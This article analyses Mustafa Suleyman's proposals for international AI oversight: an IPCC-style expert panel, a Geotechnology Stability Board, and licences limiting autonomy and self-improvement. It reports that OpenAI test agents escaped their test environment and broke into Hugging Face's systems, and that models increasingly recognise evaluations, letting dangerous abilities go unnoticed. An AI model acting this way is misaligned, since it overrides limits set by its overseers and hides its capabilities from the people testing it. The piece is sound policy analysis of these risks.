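# Mustafa Suleyman's proposals for international AI oversight

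## Suleyman's career and the three institutions he proposed in August 2023

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI and now runs Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own AI models. Since 2023 he has campaigned in articles and interviews for outside control of his industry. He wants an international panel of experts on AI, government licences for powerful systems, and outside checks on the companies. He also wants limits on AI's autonomy (its ability to pursue goals with little human direction) and on using AI to improve itself. In August 2023 he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer set out the international part of this programme in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI power paradox* (2023).

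Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and he took charge of applying its research to Google's products. In September 2016 DeepMind, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for working out good practice in the field. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its interim co-chairs (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). The Partnership holds discussions and makes recommendations but sets no rules, and Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that it did not intend to lobby governments. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. He was Inflection's chief executive when the essay appeared.

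Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024 to head the new Microsoft AI, and several of Inflection's staff came with him (Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Two years later a reorganisation moved the Copilot assistant to another executive and left Suleyman to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Nadella and Suleyman gave the aim as "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability (*Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Suleyman still held the post in September 2026, when Herrera interviewed him about safety (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He therefore argues for restraints on the same systems he competes to build.

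### The argument of the essay

The paradox of the title is that AI creates problems for governments and changes so fast that those problems become harder to solve. Bremmer and Suleyman begin with the speed of this change. A model's size is roughly gauged by its parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training. OpenAI's first large language model, GPT-1, had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-4, five years later, supposedly had more than a trillion. For a decade, developers had increased the computation behind the most powerful models tenfold every year. Bremmer and Suleyman contrast this pace with that of the EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law then in preparation, which would apply in full only from 2026. They expected models to have changed beyond recognition by then.

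AI also spreads easily. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online in early March 2023, within days of its release. Training a frontier model takes scarce and expensive hardware, but a finished model needs much less hardware to run and costs almost nothing to copy.

Outside China, a handful of companies, rather than governments, decide what the models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand most of what they are making. Bremmer calls such a world "technopolar". In *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, a summary for GZERO Media, which he founded, he describes it as a world in which technology firms in effect exercise sovereignty over their digital domains.

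The argument for global rules depends on a contrast with climate change. Emissions cuts add up, so a country that refuses to cut reduces the total only by its own share. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety is only as strong as its weakest link, because a single "breakout" model from a careless country or company could do harm everywhere. This fits some dangers much better than others. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens people across borders, but job losses, surveillance and biased decisions, which they also list, mostly affect people where the systems are used, and a country can reduce them at home whatever its neighbours do.

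Bremmer and Suleyman call their remedy technoprudentialism, after "macroprudential" bank regulation. Macroprudential policy watches the financial system as a whole, because a supervisor who checks banks one at a time may find each one sound and miss that they all hold the same bad loans and will fail together. Mehta (2026) describes a similar problem for AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. A trick that gets round one laboratory's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single laboratory's review can catch up. Bremmer and Suleyman use the comparison more loosely. They want institutions that find and limit AI's threats to global stability without stifling innovation, much as financial authorities try to prevent crashes without stopping growth.

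### Five principles

The authors want AI governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted.

Precaution means acting before harm occurs, because some of the possible harms are vast and irreversible. Its most practical consequence is that the developer or owner would have to show that a system is safe "above some reasonable threshold", and a regulator would no longer have to wait for trouble before acting. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say what the threshold is or who would judge it, and their phrase could mean either a required level of safety or a level of capability at which the duty begins. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it’s too late* summarized the principle as "rules should do no harm", which nearly reverses it. The original asks rule-makers to prevent harm from AI, even if this burdens developers.

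Agility would require regulators to keep revising their rules as the systems change. Suleyman and his co-author gave a fuller reason four months later in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They argued that a rule a parliament passes today may be irrelevant in a few months, so governments should agree on principles before they tie regulators to rigid regimes.

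Inclusion would mean that AI developers attend international summits and sign agreements alongside states, because Bremmer and Suleyman believe rules that leave out the people who control the technology will fail. States would keep a final veto, and scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part. Bremmer and Suleyman warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulators to serve its own interests, but they leave it to governments to guard against this and do not explain how. Their example of a good mixed forum is the Partnership on AI, and they do not mention at that point that Suleyman had co-chaired it. The example is doubtful because the digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, complaining that civil society's role there was shrinking and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes.

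Because of the weakest-link argument, the rules would have to be impermeable, covering every country and every stage of the AI business, from chip manufacture and data collection to training and final use. Joining would have to be easy and leaving difficult.

Targeting means matching the regulatory tool to the risk. Some uses of AI would need only voluntary guidance, while others would need strict enforcement. The best place to intervene might be the sale of chips in one case and the collection of data in another. To choose well, regulators would need an up-to-date catalogue of AI's effects, direct access to the important models, and staff who know how to audit them.

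### Three institutions

Bremmer and Suleyman model their proposed fact-finding body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reports to governments on the state of climate science. The IPCC (2024) assesses published literature, uses standard wording to show how certain each finding is, and does no research of its own. According to the IPCC's description of its structure, the governments of its 195 member countries take part in the review and approve the reports. A similar AI panel would report regularly on the state of the technology, judge its risks, forecast its possible development and lay out technical options for policy, but it would have no power to give orders. Bremmer and Suleyman also want the panel to be geopolitically independent, which is an odd requirement for a body modelled on the IPCC, since governments approve the IPCC's reports.

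In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), an interview from the same day as the essay, Suleyman described a body with access to all the largest commercial and academic laboratories. It would probe and audit their models, examine the training data, and share the weaknesses it found so that competitors could repair their own systems. These inspections would give it a stronger role than the IPCC, which does not carry out any. Climate scientists publish their measurements, but much of what a panel would need to know about a frontier model is held by the company that made it. A panel that only read published work would therefore see what the companies chose to show. Inspectors would need legal powers or the companies' consent, and the essay does not explain how the panel would get either. Suleyman returned to the idea in October 2023, when he and several co-authors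 proposed an International Panel on AI Safety.

Suleyman and his co-author propose something closer to arms control between the United States and China. They reject nuclear treaties as a general model for AI, since software is far easier to copy than a warhead and companies hold most of it. But they keep verification, which lets rivals who distrust each other check that both are keeping a bargain. A third party, which they do not name, would propose limits and police them, and monitors would track the advanced chips and data centres that AI requires. The purpose is to prevent an all-out race and to slow the spread of dangerous systems to everyone else.

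The technology for the more ambitious checks was still missing in 2026. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international plans of this sort depend on chips that meter their own computation, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, enforcement through the hardware, and ways to verify all this without exposing secrets. None of these yet exists at the standard governance would require. Inspectors could still count chips and visit buildings, but counting chips does not show what the chips computed. In their IMF article, Bremmer and Suleyman had acknowledged that they expected verification to be harder for AI than it had been for nuclear weapons.

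Suleyman and Bremmer propose a Geotechnology Stability Board for emergencies, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). At the FSB, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the main economies look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate a response. The new board would do the same for shocks from AI. National regulators and standard-setting bodies would support it, and it would deal directly with the large technology companies, which the two men compare to systemically important banks. On PBS, Bremmer likened the board to the way governments handled the 2008 financial crisis and contrasted it with the United Nations.

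The board's most striking power is over open models, which anyone can download and run. If somebody uploads an extremely dangerous one, the board must have the authority to take it down or direct national authorities to do so. "Some level of online censorship will be necessary," Bremmer and Suleyman write. The FSB has no comparable power. It has no treaty basis and its policies do not legally bind its members, as the FSB states. It decides by consensus, according to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*. It gets results because the officials who take part have the authority to carry out its decisions in their own countries.

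A board that gave orders about websites would therefore need a treaty or national laws giving it that power, and it would have to give up consensus or accept that one member could block a takedown. Mehta, who develops the banking comparison in detail, leaves enforcement to national bodies. Banking works the same way, with the Basel Committee writing the standards and each country's supervisor applying them. Even a national regime of this kind can be unstable. The United States tightened its framework for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023, Mehta notes, and in 2026 its regulators proposed to undo part of the change.

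### An illustration: a dangerous model posted online

In a hypothetical case where all three institutions exist, a small developer trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, then posts the model file on a public website.

The expert panel is most likely to help before Monday. If the developer gives it access, its testers may find the hazard and warn people. But Suleyman's description covers the largest laboratories, so the panel would probably overlook a small developer. After the upload, the panel can study the model and tell governments how serious the danger is, but it cannot remove the file.

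Chip monitoring helps only if a training run is large enough to be noticed in a monitored data centre. A developer who adapted another group's open model on rented computers would leave little trace. Once a model is released, monitors have almost nothing to act on. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that governments can do little to stop models from spreading after training, because running them takes far fewer chips than training them.

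On Monday afternoon, the Geotechnology Stability Board can order the website to delete the file, or instruct the authorities in the site's home country to have it deleted, and it can warn other companies to look for copies. If it had only the Financial Stability Board's powers, it could only ask for the file to be removed. Either way, it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy could repost the model from a country outside the scheme. "The AI Power Paradox" suggests that the United States and China might cooperate on "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation, but does not describe them. Presumably these would disable copies on other people's machines, which is a much bigger step than a takedown.

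So in a case like this, most of the protection would have to come before release, from the developer's burden of proof and from the licences, safety tests and product approvals that the essay mentions in a single sentence as other things governments will need.

### Existing policy work and the demand for no gaps

*Foreign Affairs* published a letter objecting that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored years of existing policy work. The objection is partly fair. They discuss the AI Act, the British government's voluntary approach, the G7's "Hiroshima process" on AI and the UN Secretary-General's call for a global watchdog. They also welcome the voluntary safety pledges that seven companies, including Inflection, made in July 2023, but say these cannot replace binding law. However, most of the AI policy they cite dates from the few months before they wrote, and they cite it largely to show that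 it falls short. They then call for a new framework "from the ground up", which is odd because their three proposed institutions all borrow from older ones. They never consider whether an existing body could do part of the work.

Their IMF article does not reply to the letter, but it gives governments more credit, citing the UN's new advisory body on AI, the British safety summit of November 2023 and a call by the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for a body like the IPCC to monitor AI risk. It also states that governments "woke up" in 2023, which again leaves out the earlier years of policy work.

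The essay's own account of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing raises a deeper problem for its demand for rules without gaps. According to the essay, each government fears the other's lead more than any risk from AI itself, and both would regard a pause as unilateral disarmament. Yet the essay also says that each of the three regimes would have to operate universally, with all the major AI players taking part. If both claims are true, the design cannot work until the two governments change their minds.

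Suleyman and Bremmer hope the United States and China will cooperate because neither government wants criminals, or some future self-replicating AI, to take power away from the state. On PBS, Bremmer added that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited nuclear arms with much less in common. Asked in the same interview whether Washington and Beijing could find common ground, he answered "not tomorrow", and thought it would probably take some crises first. He said he and Suleyman had written the essay to get leaders thinking before that happened. By their own principle of precaution, however, cooperation that waits for a crisis comes too late.

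A patchier outcome looks more likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, raises the possibility that AI governance will grow into a "regime complex", a collection of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge. That would fail the weakest-link standard, but rules that bound most of the large developers could still make dangerous models rarer, delay them and give defenders time to prepare, even if a determined builder elsewhere could evade the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman leave room for this when they ask for governance "as impermeable as possible", but a few lines later they ask for it to be "watertight everywhere". The IMF article keeps the stricter standard, on the grounds that a single defection could let a dangerous model escape.

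## The proposed expert panel and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

Two months after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Suleyman developed its idea for a fact-finding body into a separate proposal. He and Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), which the Financial Times published on 19 October. They offered the panel as a practical outcome for the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host.

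Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out seven design principles. Schmidt and Bremmer signed this text too. The other signatories were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; the historian Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The proposal is a short summary of the panel's design with a list of unsolved problems, whereas the newspaper article argues for creating a panel.

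### What the panel would do

Suleyman and Schmidt argued that politicians were under pressure to regulate AI without knowing what it was, how fast it was developing or where the worst risks lay. The panel would tell lawmakers which models exist, what each can do, who is using them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years. It would report regularly on risks and likely timelines, warn early of trouble, and encourage companies everywhere to report on their systems in the same way.

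The panel would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, because Suleyman and Schmidt thought a more active role would bring conflicts of interest. Computer scientists and other researchers would staff and lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Suleyman and Schmidt expected the panel's narrow scope to keep it inexpensive.

The first Carnegie principle is global engagement. The panel would include experts from around the world so that governments and companies everywhere trust its results. Scientists would lead the work and keep it free of commercial bias. The panel would cover only safety and security, leaving other AI questions to other forums. It would stay out of politics by never acquiring power to regulate or make policy. It would improve the benchmarks, or standard tests, used to track AI's progress, and it would have stable funding so that nobody could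 influence its findings by threatening its budget.

Suleyman and colleagues define the remaining principle, impartiality, as respect for companies' intellectual property, so that every major developer feels comfortable sharing detailed information. Most readers would instead expect impartiality to mean treating all companies and countries alike. Respecting intellectual property is a condition for getting data, but it does little to make the panel's judgements fair.

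The benchmark principle also allows some research despite the ban on it. Where good measures of AI's abilities do not exist, the panel would "help produce them", and designing a sound test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is research in the ordinary sense. The signatories say the panel would be purely fact-finding "initially", which leaves room for a larger, unspecified role later.

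The proposal left four matters for later: long-term funding, broad international support, the panel's governing structure, and how to keep it out of political controversy. These would largely determine whether the panel was independent. Members chosen by governments would have different loyalties from members who choose each other, and the summary does not specify which method the panel would use.

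### Getting information from companies

The October texts leave out the audits that Suleyman had described to PBS in August. Companies would report to a body they trusted before any law required it. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* relies on expectations and shared standards to make them transparent. If a company refused full access, the panel would collect whatever information was public.

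This version is much easier to start because it needs no treaty or legislation. But a developer that has found something alarming in its own model has the least reason to share it, and the panel could not force it to. Neither text deals with the difficulty that confidential reports would create. Outsiders could not check the evidence for a warning based on trade secrets, but if the panel used only what it could publish, it would know little more than any careful reader.

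### Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. That week, in *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed his own global expert panel, nominated by the attending countries, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. Chan and Lawless (2023) reported for the Associated Press that delegates from 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on AI's dangers. The countries present, the EU and the UN also agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

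Suleyman attended the summit as chief executive of Inflection AI, but there is little record of what he did there. The fullest account is City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit*, which covers his remarks to a small group of journalists. He wanted regulators to start with the largest companies, including his own, because they had the resources and were building the largest models. He called open-source AI "a real conundrum" because it helped academics and small startups but also gave anyone the means to have a huge effect on the world. He was pleased that delegates were discussing which capabilities governments would regulate over the next five to ten years.

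According to some accounts of the summit, Suleyman added that he would not rule out a pause in AI development within about five years, but City AM did not report this remark. The UK government's summary of one roundtable at the summit mentions greater restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", while safety research continued, but it does not attribute the idea to Suleyman. The remark would fit his later interest in limits on AI, but it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2023.

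### The two bodies that governments set up

The scientific report agreed at Bletchley came first. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it, and 75 experts contributed to an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and an advisory panel whose members came from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and describes a process close to the one Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted. An independent team writes the report with full discretion over its content, draws on existing research, and makes no policy recommendations. Because AI can change a lot in a year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues also published an update on capabilities, *International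 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), between the two editions.

The UN's version is broader and more formal. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. The panel does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

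The United Nations released the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). A first brief followed on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Governments had an expert account of the incident within months, the sort of early warning that Suleyman and Schmidt had in mind.

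The table sets both bodies against the seven Carnegie principles.

| IPAIS principle | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Global engagement | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, China among them; the 2026 list omits the United States | Members come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of one nationality |
| Led by scientists | Yes: the writing team controls the text | Mostly: experts write, but the General Assembly appoints them |
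| Focus on safety and security | Yes, and more strictly since 2026, when the writers dropped bias, privacy and copyright | No: it also covers economics, culture, human rights and AI's benefits |
| Impartiality, in the sense of protecting company secrets | Companies comment on drafts; the writers use existing research | Members use existing research; the founding resolution sets up no channel for confidential data |
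| Distance from politics | It makes no recommendations, but a British government institute supplies part of the secretariat | It makes no prescriptions, but the General Assembly may decide whether it continues |
| New benchmarks | The writers collect other people's measurements | The same |
| Stable, independent funding | It relies on the British institute and on Mila, a Quebec research institute, for its secretariat | It relies on voluntary donations and existing UN resources |

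The safety report matches IPAIS more closely in focus and authorship. The UN panel comes closer to the hoped-for worldwide membership, but it lacks the narrow scope that Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep such a body cheap and impartial. Neither has privileged access to the companies' data, so in that respect governments built the fallback version of IPAIS, which would carefully collect what is already known.

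Neither body should be credited to Suleyman. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in July, with the IPCC as one model, and cited earlier proposals. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, made a similar call in October, and Sunak proposed the panel that most resembles the one Bengio came to lead. Bengio and colleagues trace their mandate to the governments at Bletchley. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's high-level advisory body on AI. Bremmer sat on that advisory body, so his work with Suleyman may have had some effect, but the UN panel's founding resolution does not mention IPAIS. Cuéllar, Carnegie, RAND and Anthropic, who were among those behind the Carnegie text, later reviewed drafts of the safety report's 2026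 edition. Microsoft, by then Suleyman's employer, did too, but these reviews do not show that IPAIS shaped the design.

### Is the science mature enough?

The IPCC summarises a large scientific literature that has no equivalent in AI safety. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national rivalries. Measurement has since become harder in a way that does not affect climate science. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

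A panel can be useful even if it has no consensus to report. A minister who hears one expert predict catastrophe and another call the idea absurd needs to know which parts of the dispute rest on evidence. The interim report took this approach, summarizing what scientists knew and disagreed about at the time, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that its 96 contributors still differed on questions "minor and major".

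That reply holds only if a panel reports its disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the UN panel presented a broad consensus in place of its differences and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They also object that the panel relies heavily on developers' test scores for its claims about capabilities, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. A panel that cannot inspect anything will find this reliance hard to avoid, and dropping the August plan for audits made it more likely.

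### The absence of governments

Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC for its independence and proposed a similar panel without diplomats. But governments approve the IPCC's reports and help define the questions it examines, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that this involvement gives the findings political legitimacy. A minister would find it awkward to dismiss a summary that their own delegation approved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Pouget and Dennis also recommended involving policymakers as the IPCC does.

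There is also a good case against using the IPCC as a model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They added that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change, compared with the upper range of the models. Approval is also slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years, by which time any assessment of a frontier model would be out of date.

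Negotiators at the UN split over the same question. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, and rich countries fiercely opposed giving them any way to influence it. The resulting panel has the kind of legitimacy problems Oweke describes, and its most important absentee is the United States, home to most leading AI companies. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and Bengio confirmed that the United States had also declined to back the 2026 safety report after commenting on drafts. An IPCC-style approval process would probably not have won American support, because the delegation objected to the UN having any role in AI. It would, however, have let the United States delay or weaken the text. On balance, Suleyman and Schmidt were right to keep governments away from the wording, but they underestimated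 how much political support that would lose.

### Companies designing their own assessor

Suleyman and Amodei ran companies that IPAIS would have assessed, and Schmidt had run Google. They helped design a body that could not regulate or inspect, and that promised to protect corporate secrets. A sceptic might understandably suspect them of choosing a weak watchdog.

The signatories' best defence is that a voluntary panel needs the companies, since nobody else has the data, and that asking for scrutiny early is better than resisting it. Four of the seven signatories came from outside the industry. The summary also calls for freedom from commercial bias, but it does not mention any rule for disclosing financial interests, which is a basic safeguard. The IPCC requires its experts to declare conflicts of interest at the outset, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025)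 describes.

The UN General Assembly was stricter than the IPAIS signatories. It requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and appointed members must keep their disclosures current. Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Microsoft's representative leads an AI for Good laboratory in Kenya and does not build the company's frontier models. Four members out of forty cannot dictate a report, and a panel without anyone from industry would lose some expertise. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of individual members' interests. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not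 evidence of capture, but it leaves outsiders unable to rule capture out. They want the panel to fix this with published declarations, a standing conflicts committee and pooled funding.

### Facts before rules

Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that lawmakers must understand the technology "before we charge head first into over-regulating." A company that wanted to put off regulation could make the same argument for years, because each new model raises new questions. Their position also fits badly with the precaution Suleyman and Bremmer had demanded in August.

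The UN panel's members now say that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and also warn that governments that act too early may become stuck with measures that do not work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when the panel's preliminary report came out (United Nations, 2026).

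The IPAIS design does not require governments to wait for the panel before regulating AI. Suleyman and Schmidt expected the panel to help "even before legal mechanisms come into play", so they assumed that laws would follow, and Suleyman argued elsewhere for licences. Tucker and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI were already in operation when the UN panel first reported. Delay is therefore a danger mainly in countries whose governments want a reason not to act.

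Barring the panel from proposing policy has a less obvious drawback. Suleyman and Schmidt quote the IPCC's mandate, which includes "options for adaptation and mitigation", but their own panel would track other people's solutions without proposing policy itself. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that at a session in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, identified a missing step between scientific findings and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists describe several possible policies and their likely consequences without picking one. For instance, a finding that safety tests have become less reliable could come with an estimate of what longer testing, later release or closer monitoring would each achieve. This would be more useful to a small government with few AI specialists than the finding alone, and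 it would still leave the decision to politicians.

### The charge of alarmism

Norman Lewis opposed the panel in *AI hysteria is out of control*, an article for the British magazine Spiked. He argued that experts were the source of the most misleading claims about AI. Giving them an official panel, he said, would make their fears harder to challenge and move the debate out of public view, into the offices of large companies and government agencies. He regarded the IPCC as a device for ending debate on climate policy and expected a panel modelled on it to do the same for AI.

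Lewis wrongly wrote that the panel would regulate AI, which Suleyman and Schmidt had expressly ruled out. He also thought AI was "a million miles away" from acting on its own in the world, which the break-in at Hugging Face has since disproved. His description of the IPCC omits the role of governments, many of which answer to voters.

He had a stronger case about who chooses the questions. Tucker and colleagues, whose politics are far from his, could not find out why the UN panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave much less space to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They noticed that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train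 the systems. He thinks the panel made a political choice in trying to look neutral, because a law that adopts the definition may obscure who is responsible.

No panel can fully follow the Carnegie principle of staying out of politics, because scientists who refrain from recommending laws must still decide which risks to study first and what to call them. Britain's delegate had asked the new UN panel to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and Tucker and colleagues were still asking for them in July 2026.

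## Licences and limits on autonomy and self-improvement

An expert panel could report that a system was dangerous but could not stop anyone from building it, so Suleyman looked to national governments to do that. In September 2023, a month after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, he told interviewers that powerful AI systems should need a government licence. He also wanted limits on autonomy and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, including its own successors, so that each gain speeds up the next. By November 2025 he was pursuing recursive self-improvement at Microsoft.

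### What he asked for in 2023

Suleyman called for licences in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the week his book came out. His model was aviation, where he said "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made aircraft "unbelievably safe". He suggested that the thinking behind American export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He wanted AI banned altogether in some settings, such as election campaigns. He said he saw no real harm from AI yet, but would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate late.

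Suleyman discussed self-improvement the same month in *DeepMind's cofounder*, Heaven's (2023) interview with him for MIT Technology Review. In remarks that Business Insider quoted, he said nobody would want an AI to "update its own code without you having oversight". "Maybe that should even be a licensed activity," he added, comparing it to handling anthrax or nuclear materials. Before a talk in California on 5 October, he proposed a short list of rules: no electioneering by AI, no digital counterfeits of people, and "limited recursive self-improvement" (UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*).

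Suleyman's comparisons with aircraft and anthrax suggest different kinds of licence, and he did not choose between them. An aviation regulator approves an aircraft design before anyone may carry passengers in it. A laboratory that keeps anthrax needs approval for its staff, building and procedures, and inspectors come back to check them. The laboratory model suits self-improvement better, because a system that keeps changing soon differs from the one the regulator approved.

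He also wavered on how hard this would be. Heaven reports that he called for robust regulation and did not expect it to be difficult to achieve. But the introduction to his essay of 6 September, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), states that no one has a plan for regulating AI. Marketplace's radio interview with him the next day, *It’s imperative* (2023), ran under a headline that called containment "nearly impossible".

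### Why autonomy and self-improvement

Suleyman gave his reasons most fully in a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He distinguished the danger of people misusing a model from the danger of the model itself, and he considered misuse the nearer problem. He saw no evidence that a runaway "intelligence explosion" required developers to slow down, and he thought danger from the models themselves was about ten years away.

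He told 80,000 Hours that two design choices could bring that date forward. One was to make models autonomous by default, so that they could set their own goals, learn to use any tool and make decisions without human oversight. The other was to let models rewrite their own code and retrain themselves on fresh data, producing new weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

Letting a system set its own goals and letting it retrain itself weaken different safeguards. When a person sets the task, somebody can notice if the system strays from it, and somebody is responsible for the result. A system that picks its own goals has no assigned task to stray from. If a model retrains itself after passing its safety tests, the results describe only the earlier version. A system with both capabilities could change its goals and its abilities before anyone examined it again.

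Suleyman objected to AI systems that choose their own tasks, but not to those that carry out tasks people set. He told Heaven that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, was just a phase. The next stage would be "interactive AI", in which bots carry out the tasks people set them by calling on other software and other people. He also treated intelligence and autonomy as separable. In the Marketplace interview he said a machine might replicate human intelligence within three years, but he allowed ten for dangerous autonomy, a gap that only makes sense if autonomy is something engineers decide to add.

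By 2026 that assumption looked weaker. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped a controlled test environment. OpenAI had not set out to build agents that would do so. A system built without a "choose your own goals" feature can still pursue an assigned goal by means nobody approved.

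In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman complained that an "obsession with superintelligence" had been a "seismic distraction" in the policy debate. Officials who heard about AI taking over concluded that the subject was speculative and had nothing to do with them, so he advised campaigners to talk about misuse. This was reasonable advice for persuading officials in 2023, but he did not follow it consistently. His case to Axios for licences rested on keeping AI under human control, a concern much closer to AI takeover than to misuse.

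### What a licence would have to specify

A licensing law has to specify which systems need a licence, what applicants must prove, who decides, and what happens to a company that proceeds without one.

Suleyman gave one hint about the threshold for requiring a licence. He told Axios that AI companies would be "welcoming government in" once they were "100x larger" than the frontier models of the day. He did not say whether he meant parameters, computation or something else. If he meant computation, the tenfold yearly growth that he and Bremmer had cited in August would have reached that threshold in about two years, in the autumn of 2025. Computation is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since much smaller open models had already matched GPT-3. A threshold based on what a model can do would track danger more closely, but a regulator would have to test a model after it was built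 to learn whether it needed a licence.

Suleyman did not propose a test, and AI has none as dependable as those in aviation, where engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the loads it will bear in flight. This is partly because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

He also did not name an authority or say when a company would have to apply. Applying just before release might be early enough to address misuse, but it would be too late for self-improvement, because the risky work takes place inside the laboratory, possibly months earlier. A licence for self-improvement would have to cover training and internal use, which would require inspectors on the premises.

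He also did not specify a penalty. An aviation authority can ground a fleet, but an AI regulator could not recall an open model after its release, even if it fined the company, ordered it to delete the model or cut off its supply of chips. The 2023 proposal therefore had a vague threshold and no test, authority or penalty. That is understandable in an interview, but these details determine whether a licence would restrict companies or only add paperwork.

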